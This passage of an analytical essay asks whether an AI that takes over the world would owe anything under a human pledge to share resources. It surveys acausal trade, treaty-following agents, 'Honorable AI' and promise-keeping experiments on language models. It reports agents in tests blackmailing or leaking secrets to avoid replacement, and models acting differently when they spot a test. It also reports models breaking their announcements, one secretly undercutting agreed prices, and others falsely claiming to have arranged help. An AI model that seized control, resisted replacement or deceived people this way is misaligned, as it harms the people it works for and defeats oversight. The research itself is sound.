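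Greenblatt also gives reasons for an AI to keep humans alive that don't involve its release. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that doing so would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use up well under a billionth of its long-run resources. An AI might accept that loss because it cared slightly about humans, or because aliens or others would compensate it. He thinks an AI that took over would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motive of this kind. He still expects such a takeover to kill about half of all people, with about a 25% chance of killing everyone. One reader who found the reasoning sensible put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

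Greenblatt could be right about all this without giving a non-party a reason to keep the pledge, which is for 20 percent rather than a billionth. The motives he describes would also exist if nobody had signed a pledge.

### Trade with worlds where humans kept control

Some of the compensation might come from other humans. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, history divides into branches, and humans may keep control of AI in some of them. Those humans could use some of their resources to give an AI in another branch what it wants, if it spares the humans in its own branch. The two sides can never communicate, but each might work out what the other would do. Decision theorists call this acausal trade.

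Such a trade could benefit both sides. Suppose humans keep control in half the branches and an AI wins in the other half, with 10,000 units at stake in each. Humans have logarithmic utility and keep 1 unit where they lose. The AI values all units equally, wherever they are. If humans spend 1,100 units on the AI's goals where they win, and the AI gives humans 1,000 where it wins, the AI's average rises from 5,000 units to 5,050. For humans, the prospects were worth as much as a guaranteed 100 units before the trade and are worth as much as a guaranteed 2,980 or so after it.

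Humans in this trade would have an advantage over the people who released the AI. If the humans in the trade had a trustworthy superintelligent AI of their own, it might predict the distant AI's conduct well enough to reward only real sharing. This would remove the main difficulty that Soares raised.

But humans might keep control in too few branches to obtain much. If they controlled 1% of the branches and gave up half their resources, they could obtain at most about 50 units in each of the others, or 0.5%. To obtain the full 20% by giving up half, they would need to control about 29% of the branches. They would also have to work out what the AIs in other branches wanted, which might be paperclips in one and gold obelisks in another.

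Soares doubts that they would want to trade, since they could spend the same resources on happy lives in their own branch. This is a good objection for someone who thinks twice as many happy lives are twice as good, but a much weaker one for someone who would rather have a small, good future in every branch than an enormous one in a few.

Noosphere89 argues that rarity doesn't matter, because an infinite multiverse contains infinitely many humans and infinitely many misaligned AIs, so the two sides are equally strong and should get half each. A commenter replied that infinite groups can still have different weights. For example, there are infinitely many multiples of a hundred, but someone who picks a whole number at random between one and a million will rarely pick one. Infinity therefore doesn't justify a share of a half, or of a fifth.

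The terms of such a trade would depend on how many branches each side controlled and what each wanted. The pledge would affect them only if it changed what human winners did. Humans could promise, before they knew which branch they were in, to reward AIs elsewhere that shared. If they kept that promise, it could give an AI victor a reason to share that it would not otherwise have. The original pledge contains no such promise, because it requires human winners to share only with the other human power.

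### Bostrom's cosmic norms

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that a new superintelligence may have to take account of much more powerful beings, which he calls the "cosmic host". They might be advanced alien civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation that contains our world, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite, or one of many.

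The host could influence places it can't reach. Its members might predict how a distant AI behaves and use that prediction to decide what to do with their own resources, in ways the AI cares about. They might also predict and respond to one another, and so arrive at common norms without ever meeting. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be better than humans at working out what these norms are, and he expects it would follow them if it had prudential reasons to. If the reasons were only moral, it might follow them only if it cared about morality for its own sake.

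This argument is also about dependence, with the host in the driver's role. It avoids the problem of human ignorance, since the host could presumably predict a superintelligence well. But nobody knows what the host's norms require. Bostrom mostly discusses how humans should build AI, and he allows that members of the host might conflict with one another. He also considers that most of them might be AIs that escaped their makers' intentions. Such a host might not care whether a new AI shared with its makers.

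A norm in favour of keeping one's agreements would apply to the two powers, but not to an AI that had made none. The pledge would matter if the host wanted newcomers to respect existing arrangements. Bostrom compares a new member of the cosmic community to an immigrant, who may have moral reason to obey laws he had no part in making. But the laws in this comparison are the host's, not those of the AI's home planet. Bostrom also warns against insisting on whichever division of influence seems fairest to us. The two powers would be doing something close to that if they expected the host to enforce their 20%.

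### A reason to pay without a debt

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a variation on the hitchhiker's problem that involves no promise. A woman shows an agent two transparent boxes, one of which holds $1,000. She has put $1,000,000 in the other only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent following functional decision theory leaves the $1,000 for the same reason it would pay the driver. But it doesn't owe anyone that money, and taking it wouldn't wrong the woman.

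An obligation can also exist without this kind of reason. If a hitchhiker promises to pay a driver who would have rescued him anyway, functional decision theory gives him no reason to pay, but he still owes the money. An AI that refused to share when sharing was the better policy would be mistaken about its own interests. The losers could call it irrational, but they would need another argument to show that it had wronged them.

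Gauthier would have rejected this distinction, because he thought moral duties just are the constraints that rational agents accept for mutual benefit. On his view, an AI that had gained a benefit from humans by sharing might have a moral duty to share. But he would have had no grounds for extending that duty to an AI that the signatories would have treated the same way whatever it was going to do.

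## Making the AI a party, or building it to act as one

Until an AI takes control, humans decide how to train it and what to offer it. They could train it to behave as though the sharing pledge bound it, or ask it for a promise of its own. If the training succeeds, the AI could comply without having any obligation to do so. A promise could create an obligation, but the AI might still break it.

### Instructing an AI to assume it is bound

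O'Keefe, who helped devise the Windfall Clause, gave an example in which two AI developers, X and Y, agree to split their future profits. Y has built its AI to maximise the value of Y's shares, and X worries that this AI will secretly set up a second AI that earns money and sends cheques directly to Y's shareholders. X would struggle to claim its part because the money would never pass through Y.

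O'Keefe proposes that both developers promise that their advanced AI agents will follow the law, let a neutral inspector check this, and instruct the agents to assume that the agreement binds them. He notes that contract and agency law may not bind the agents, so the developers should write this instruction into the agreement.

Such an instruction doesn't mean the AI has promised anything. A new employee whose manager tells her to treat a supplier's code of conduct as binding may follow it exactly without having promised the supplier anything. The instruction would still be valuable if a human power won. For example, the United States could not use its AIs to hide its winnings from China. But an AI that won for itself would no longer obey the principal that gave it the instruction.

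*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to states. Such an agent would carry out its government's instructions but refuse any action that breached a particular treaty. Before accepting a task, it would look for provisions the task might breach, compare the possible readings of each, consult the rulings of any tribunal attached to the treaty, and estimate the chance of a breach. If that chance exceeded the risk the treaty allowed, it would refuse. One proposed use is for pledges to share the benefits of AI, because a country that has fallen behind in AI has little reason to trust a promise it will be unable to enforce.

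The agents would have no duties. They would be like lorries with speed limiters, which keep to the speed limit although only their drivers have a duty to. *Treaty-Following AI* calls legal personhood for the agents superfluous and possibly counterproductive. It would instead attribute their actions to the state that deployed them, under an updated reading of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. If an American agent withheld China's 20%, the United States would be in breach. If the agent had overthrown the American government, there might be no state left to hold responsible.

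The signatories would also have to rewrite their promises. Under the original pledge, each power shares only if it wins. If an AI seized control, neither power would have won, so the AI could keep everything and still follow the treaty to the letter. The treaty would have to state what an agent must do if it finds itself in control, and explicitly require it to share, because an agent that only refuses forbidden actions might never do so.

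### When the training fails

Even a perfectly drafted treaty would probably not constrain an AI that takes control against its makers' wishes, because that AI's training has already failed. If training had made it loyal to the United States and to the treaty, it would not have overthrown the United States.

Training may fail only in part. An AI might acquire the wrong goals and still keep a firm rule against taking the last fifth, just as a burglar may refuse to rob churches. A single rule may also be easier to teach than the whole of human values. But the signatories would be relying on one product of a training process that had gone badly wrong elsewhere.

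*Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges evidence of such failures. In tests, AI agents that faced replacement have blackmailed people or leaked secrets, often against direct orders, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Their stated reasoning can also mislead. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about rules of customary international law. The models described the correct method for identifying such rules, but further questioning showed that they had done a general literature search and relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit organisations. A treaty-following agent could similarly write a careful legal opinion that had little to do with how it reached its decision.

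Agents also break rules that are already in force. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) describes tests in which an AI agent works in a simulated business, with access to email, customer records and a telephone. The agent receives instructions that would normally be harmless, but following them in the test would break the European Union's AI Act or data protection law. The paper concludes that neither instructions, nor statutes, nor the AI provider's own policy binds what the agents do. Instructing an agent to assume that a pledge is binding seems unlikely to work better by itself.

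### Asking for the AI's own promise

On the strict view of promising, an AI that made its own promise would be bound by it, much as an outsider can take on the duties of a contract it never signed. Kaarel's *Honorable AI* (2025) sketches a plan for getting such a promise.

The humans first find an AI that is about as capable as a person and keeps its word even in extreme situations. They tell it that humanity is about to lose control of the world to some other AI and offer it a deal. It must destroy all attempts to build advanced AI for 1,000 years, while otherwise disturbing human life as little as possible. It must then split the universe in half and leave with its kind to live in one of the halves. If it promises to do this, the humans connect it to the outside world and let it become more capable. If it refuses, it can carry on with its life for a while, but they will eventually pause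 its world.

Dishonourable AIs would also agree to be good to humans, so agreement reveals little about which kind of AI the humans are dealing with. Kaarel doesn't intend it as a test. The essay's central claim is that an overwhelming majority of honourable AIs would not be nearly as good to humans if they had not promised to be, because the promise itself gives them their reason.

If that is right, an AI's honour does not help people who signed a pledge that the AI never joined. An AI of perfect integrity could defeat both powers, read their agreement and keep everything without breaking its word. The same AI would give up half the universe if it had promised to, because it would then be bound by an agreement it had made itself.

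The hardest part of the plan is finding an honourable AI. Kaarel imagines running many simulated civilisations that don't know about ours and reading what their members write to one another. The humans would look for someone with a good record of keeping promises who had thought carefully about cases like Parfit's hitchhiker. If honour were rare, their judgement would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one candidate in a million is honourable and always passes, while one in 100,000 of the others passes by mistake. About ten of every eleven AIs that passed would be dishonourable. For 99% of them to be honourable, the humans could mistakenly pass only about one in 100 million of the dishonourable candidates.

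Kaarel calls the plan silly, though better than the known alternatives, and doubts that a company racing its rivals could come close to carrying it out. Most humans would probably fail the test as well. Kaarel couldn't name anyone with more than a 90% chance of making such a promise to aliens and then keeping it, although some investigation might turn up such a person.

The signatories of a sharing pledge could ask an AI for less than half the universe. The revised pledge would be an obvious one for the AI to sign, since it also offers a share to an AI that loses.

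### Would an AI have any honour?

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that human honour is an accident of evolution. The benefits of a good reputation lie far in the future, and natural selection does not easily produce genes that make people keep deals only when their reputation is at stake. A general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve, and it leads people to keep some promises that bring them no benefit. An AI could learn to protect its reputation without acquiring that dislike, just as it could learn to investigate surprising things without enjoying murder mysteries.

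Not all human cultures expect people to keep promises to strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI trained on examples of kept deals would come to want something related to keeping deals but strange, much as humans, whom evolution selected for reproducing, ended up wanting ice cream.

Kaarel thinks honour is far more common among possible minds than human values are, because it needs only two fairly simple traits, never lying and being able to commit to future actions. When humans ask an AI with these traits whether it will keep a deal, it can say yes only if it means it. If it prefers the deal to no deal, it makes itself into an AI that will keep the deal and then truthfully says yes. Kaarel adds that creatures who live together have a reason to be honest about their intentions, since they could not otherwise think and plan together.

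The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kaarel's estimates are for creatures that evolve in societies, and the essay concedes that honour could be much rarer in an AI that learned by practising mathematics and inventing technology. Language models fit neither description well, because they learn from the writings of people who value promises. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals for this reason, especially if developers train them to talk like honourable people. But they expect this honourable "mask" to fail once an AI becomes superintelligent, a prediction that experiments on weaker models can't settle.

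A commenter on *Honorable AI* suggested that an AI might be honest only with minds able to check its honesty. The commenter thought that if baby-eating aliens asked a human for a promise and were easy to trick, perhaps the human should trick them. Kaarel replied that an AI benefits from being known to keep its word even to those who can't read its mind, because others will then make it more offers, and that lying about this would damage its ability to plan with its own community. But Kaarel admitted that in some settings an AI could succeed in being honest with its own kind while only pretending to be honest with humans.

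Eavesdropping is a better answer. If the driver in Parfit's example secretly listened to the stranded man talking to himself, she could judge fairly well whether he would keep his promise to pay, without reading his mind. Humans who read an AI's private discussions might be able to make their offer depend on what it would really do, as the argument from decision theory requires. But the AI would have to be unaware that they were reading, because if it suspected that someone was looking for honourable AIs, it would have a reason to write as if it were honourable.

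### Growing up, copying and rewriting

An AI that took control would probably be far more capable than it was when it made its promise. Yudkowsky and Soares think of the weaker and the stronger AI as different people, and doubt that the weaker one can bind the stronger. Though cautious about the analogy, they note that most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four.

A four-year-old's promise isn't binding, mainly because the child didn't understand it. Growing wiser doesn't by itself cancel a promise, so a woman who borrows money at thirty still owes it at sixty. An AI that understood the terms when it accepted them would therefore have a weak excuse for dropping them later. It might fairly object that no human-level mind could grasp what a fifth of all future resources was worth, but humans who sign the pledge early could say the same.

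Humans would struggle to tell in advance whether the AI would keep its promise. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI could offer people tools for inspecting its mind, but people would not know whether the tools worked.

Kaarel is more hopeful, partly because the AI might not need to improve itself much. A person who could copy themselves and run a hundred times faster might be able to get AI banned in about a year, so the deal could forbid the AI from improving itself much until it had finished. This is less reassuring for the sharing pledge, which concerns an AI that already controls most resources. Kaarel also thinks that most people would mishandle rapid self-improvement, and might come to see their friends and family much as they used to see ants.

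Copying an AI raises problems that rarely come up when humans make promises. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that it is unclear whether one individual is the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), one running instance with its own prompt, or a larger system of many instances. The answers in the table follow from ordinary ideas about promising, and some are open to dispute.

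| The AI that now controls the resources | Does the promise bind it? |
|---|---|
| The same system, now more capable | Yes, if it understood the terms when it promised |
| A copy that someone made after the promise | Probably, since it remembers promising as well as the original does |
| A copy that someone made before the promise | No, because it never promised anything |
| A system that rewrote itself to stop caring about the promise | Yes, as a debtor who takes a drug to forget his debt still owes it |
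| A system that the promisees retrained until it forgot the promise | Doubtful, since they caused the failure themselves |
| A new AI that the promisor designed | Only if it inherits the promise, though the promisor may have broken its word by building it |

In *Honorable AI*, humans make the offer to a clone while the original carries on with its life. This would be a problem if the original later took control, because it would not be a party to the promise. Lukas Finnveden, in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, suggests that humans might tell an AI that one of its copies has accepted a deal, and ask it to do its part because it shares that copy's goals. This might persuade an AI that wanted the payment too. But one copy can't promise for another without the other's authority, any more than one twin can for the other, so the humans would do better to ask each copy.

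A promise of a percentage would at least be easy to divide among copies of an AI. If a thousand copies each handed over a fifth of what they held, the combined amount would be a fifth of the total.

### Consent under pressure

Suppose Hart's gunman makes his victim promise to pay tomorrow. Most people would say the victim owes him nothing. The offer in *Honorable AI* is uncomfortably similar, because in the main version of the plan the humans delete the clone if it refuses.

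Kaarel compares the humans to the driver who finds a man dying in the desert. The driver did not put him there, just as the people making the offer would not be building the dangerous rival AI. But they would have created the clone and would delete it, and Kaarel accepts that this would be their fault. They would be more like a parent who refused to feed a child until it promised away half of its future income.

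The threat could also make the AI less likely to comply. Kaarel notes that some otherwise honourable AIs might feel entitled to say yes without meaning it if refusing would bring them unfair and terrible consequences.

Humans could drop the threat of deletion without losing their bargaining position, because refusing to release an AI that won't share is enough to give it a reason to share. *Honorable AI* suggests letting such an AI live out a natural lifespan, perhaps in a community of its own. The AI might still object to being confined at all, as a prisoner held without trial could object to buying his freedom with a fifth of his future wages. This objection is strong if the AI has interests of its own and its release would be safe, but much weaker if releasing it without a promise would put everyone else in danger.

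Developers might instead train an AI to say yes. Training doesn't always invalidate consent. Parents teach their children to keep promises, and people don't think this voids the promises those children later make. But teaching an AI to keep its promises is different from teaching it to make one particular promise. An AI that would accept any terms hasn't really agreed to these terms, and its promise is little more than the developer's own. Humans could check for this by discussing much worse terms with the AI, such as giving up 90% and receiving nothing if it lost. If it accepted those as readily as the revised pledge, its consent would mean little.

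Humans could instead ask several AIs what share each would offer and release the one that offers the most. But as Kaarel points out, an AI that doesn't intend to keep its promise can offer any share, so this method would favour dishonourable AIs.

### What humans would owe in return

People can't properly consent to an offer if they have been deceived about it, and an AI would have good reason to suspect deception. Forethought points out that developers routinely put AIs in invented situations to see how they behave. An AI can't easily tell a company's representative from a customer pretending to be one. No law protects AIs from fraud, and developers have selected, directly or indirectly, everything their AIs have seen.

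Forethought therefore drafted an honesty policy for an imaginary company called MAGMA. The company would choose a pair of text markers and promise not to deliberately deceive its AIs in any statement placed between the markers. It would filter the markers out of customers' messages, let only designated staff use them, log each use, and publish a compliance report every quarter. The policy would allow false statements between the markers in a model's initial training text and in some security tests on models that MAGMA had taught not to trust the markers.

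MAGMA would also try to ensure that each AI either knew about the policy or received no false offers of cooperation, again with an exception for some security tests. It would save the weights of every model it deployed, unless the model asked it not to, so that it could later compensate AIs harmed by helping it. The draft makes no firm commitment to compensation because the details are not yet worked out.

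The policy develops a proposal by Finnveden, who thinks a credible promise of compensation could lead AIs to treat offers as real even when they might be false. Humans would later compensate any AI that lost out by helping them. He is optimistic that future investigators, with the help of aligned superintelligent AIs, will work out which AIs deserve payment.

All this would make an AI's consent better informed, but the AI would still have to rely on the humans to pay. Under the revised pledge, they would owe a losing AI 1,000 units, and it would have no way to sue or threaten them, which would put it in almost the same position as humans after an AI victory. A developer's record of keeping smaller promises to its models would be some evidence that it would keep this one, though people who reliably repay small loans sometimes default on large ones.

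### Do language models keep their promises?

Researchers have begun to test whether language models keep their word, mostly in games with small imaginary stakes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told each of nine models what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. In one of the six games, several fishermen share a lake whose fish stock collapses if they catch too much. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29% to 68% across models.

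However, the researchers assigned these announcements to the models and told the models to maximise their own payouts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether models keep promises they make themselves. It may be better evidence of how they treat a commitment that somebody else attributes to them. That is a little closer to the position of an AI victor under the humans' pledge, except that the researchers told the models that the announcements were their own.

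In a later experiment, the same research group let models make their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five for ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, each model wrote a private plan, announced a move to its group, and then chose what to do. The experiment covered about 126,000 such turns.

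When all five players were the same model, they broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. Claude never broke its word in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort any player makes, but it broke its word 61.9% of the time in a game where someone has to volunteer to accept a lower payoff. In the games with the most broken announcements, the model had already written that it intended to deviate in more than 90% of cases.

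Not all of these deviations were betrayals. In a game where diners split the bill equally, Llama models announced that they would order expensive dishes and then ordered cheap ones, which left the whole table better off. Claude broke every announcement in the first round, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. It may have learned from the outcome of the first round. If so, the improvement should not reassure the signatories much, because a victorious AI would not have to deal again with the people it had defeated.

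The safety company Andon Labs ran a more realistic test, in which three models managed competing vending machines for a simulated year. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they could email one another under pseudonyms and soon began to coordinate their prices. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, $11,182. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), it also broke 11 agreements and secretly cut its prices after agreeing to fix them. Price-fixing is illegal in many countries, so often these agreements should not have been kept. But the model made them without intending to keep them, which is a bad sign in an AI that might be asked to sign a sharing pledge.

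An AI can fail to keep a promise for reasons other than greed. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as an office assistant that has promised a colleague to do something later, such as book a room once an agenda is final. The researchers wrote the promise, not the models. When nobody cancelled the request and the assistant had no policy to follow, the models failed to carry it out between 8% and 64% of the time, partly because one of the tasks left out information they needed.

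The models also often dropped a promise when someone without the authority to cancel it told them to. When a different colleague told the assistant directly not to bother, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise 83% of the time, although only Alice or someone she had authorised could cancel it. Adding a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a request mostly fixed this in the larger models. An AI that had promised China a fifth of the world's resources would likewise need to recognise that the United States couldn't release it from that promise. But a rule that works for the office assistant, which had nothing to gain by dropping its promise, may not work for an AI that would gain those resources.

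Models also promise things they cannot do. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked models that could not act after the conversation for help such as a reminder the next day. Four small open models promised the help, or falsely claimed to have arranged it, in 45.9% of their replies, and a frontier model did so in 4.4%. Tang and colleagues also count a promise as empty if somebody else has to carry it out and the speaker can't delegate the task, because one agent cannot directly commit another. If a model promised today that its successors would share the world's resources, that promise might well be empty in this sense.

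Tests like these are better at exposing unreliable AIs than at finding reliable ones. A model that breaks its word for imaginary money gives the signatories little reason to trust it with real power, although in some of these games it was partly following an instruction to maximise its payout. A model that always keeps its word might be honourable, or it might be waiting until it has more to gain. Researchers also can't put a model in the position of an AI victor, because they can switch it off as long as they are running the experiment.

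### Promises that someone else made

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether a language model will honour a promise made by people or by an earlier model. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* studies how models approach breaches of contract, but its findings concern the advice models might give about other people's promises, not what they would give up to keep one.

Engineers have worked on keeping obligations in force when a plan changes or a new agent takes over. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) describes software that requires a new version of an execution plan to record how each of the old version's outstanding commitments continues or ends. A commitment that continues unchanged stays with the party that already owed it. In *Do Not Restart* (2026), an agent that takes over a half-finished task must discharge every open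 obligation before it can claim success. Both systems rely on checks outside the model, which an AI victor could remove. Neither system shows whether a model would keep its predecessor's commitments if it were free to drop them.

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give a model resources to divide with another party, and vary who had promised that party 20%: the model itself, an earlier version of it, its developer, or nobody. The resources should be real, such as computing time the model could use as it liked, because a fake deal might be the kind of deception Forethought wants developers to avoid. If the model gave 20% in every case, its generosity would not depend on the promises. If it gave 20% after its developer's promise and nothing when nobody had promised, that would be the first evidence that a promise among humans can influence an AI that never agreed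 to it.
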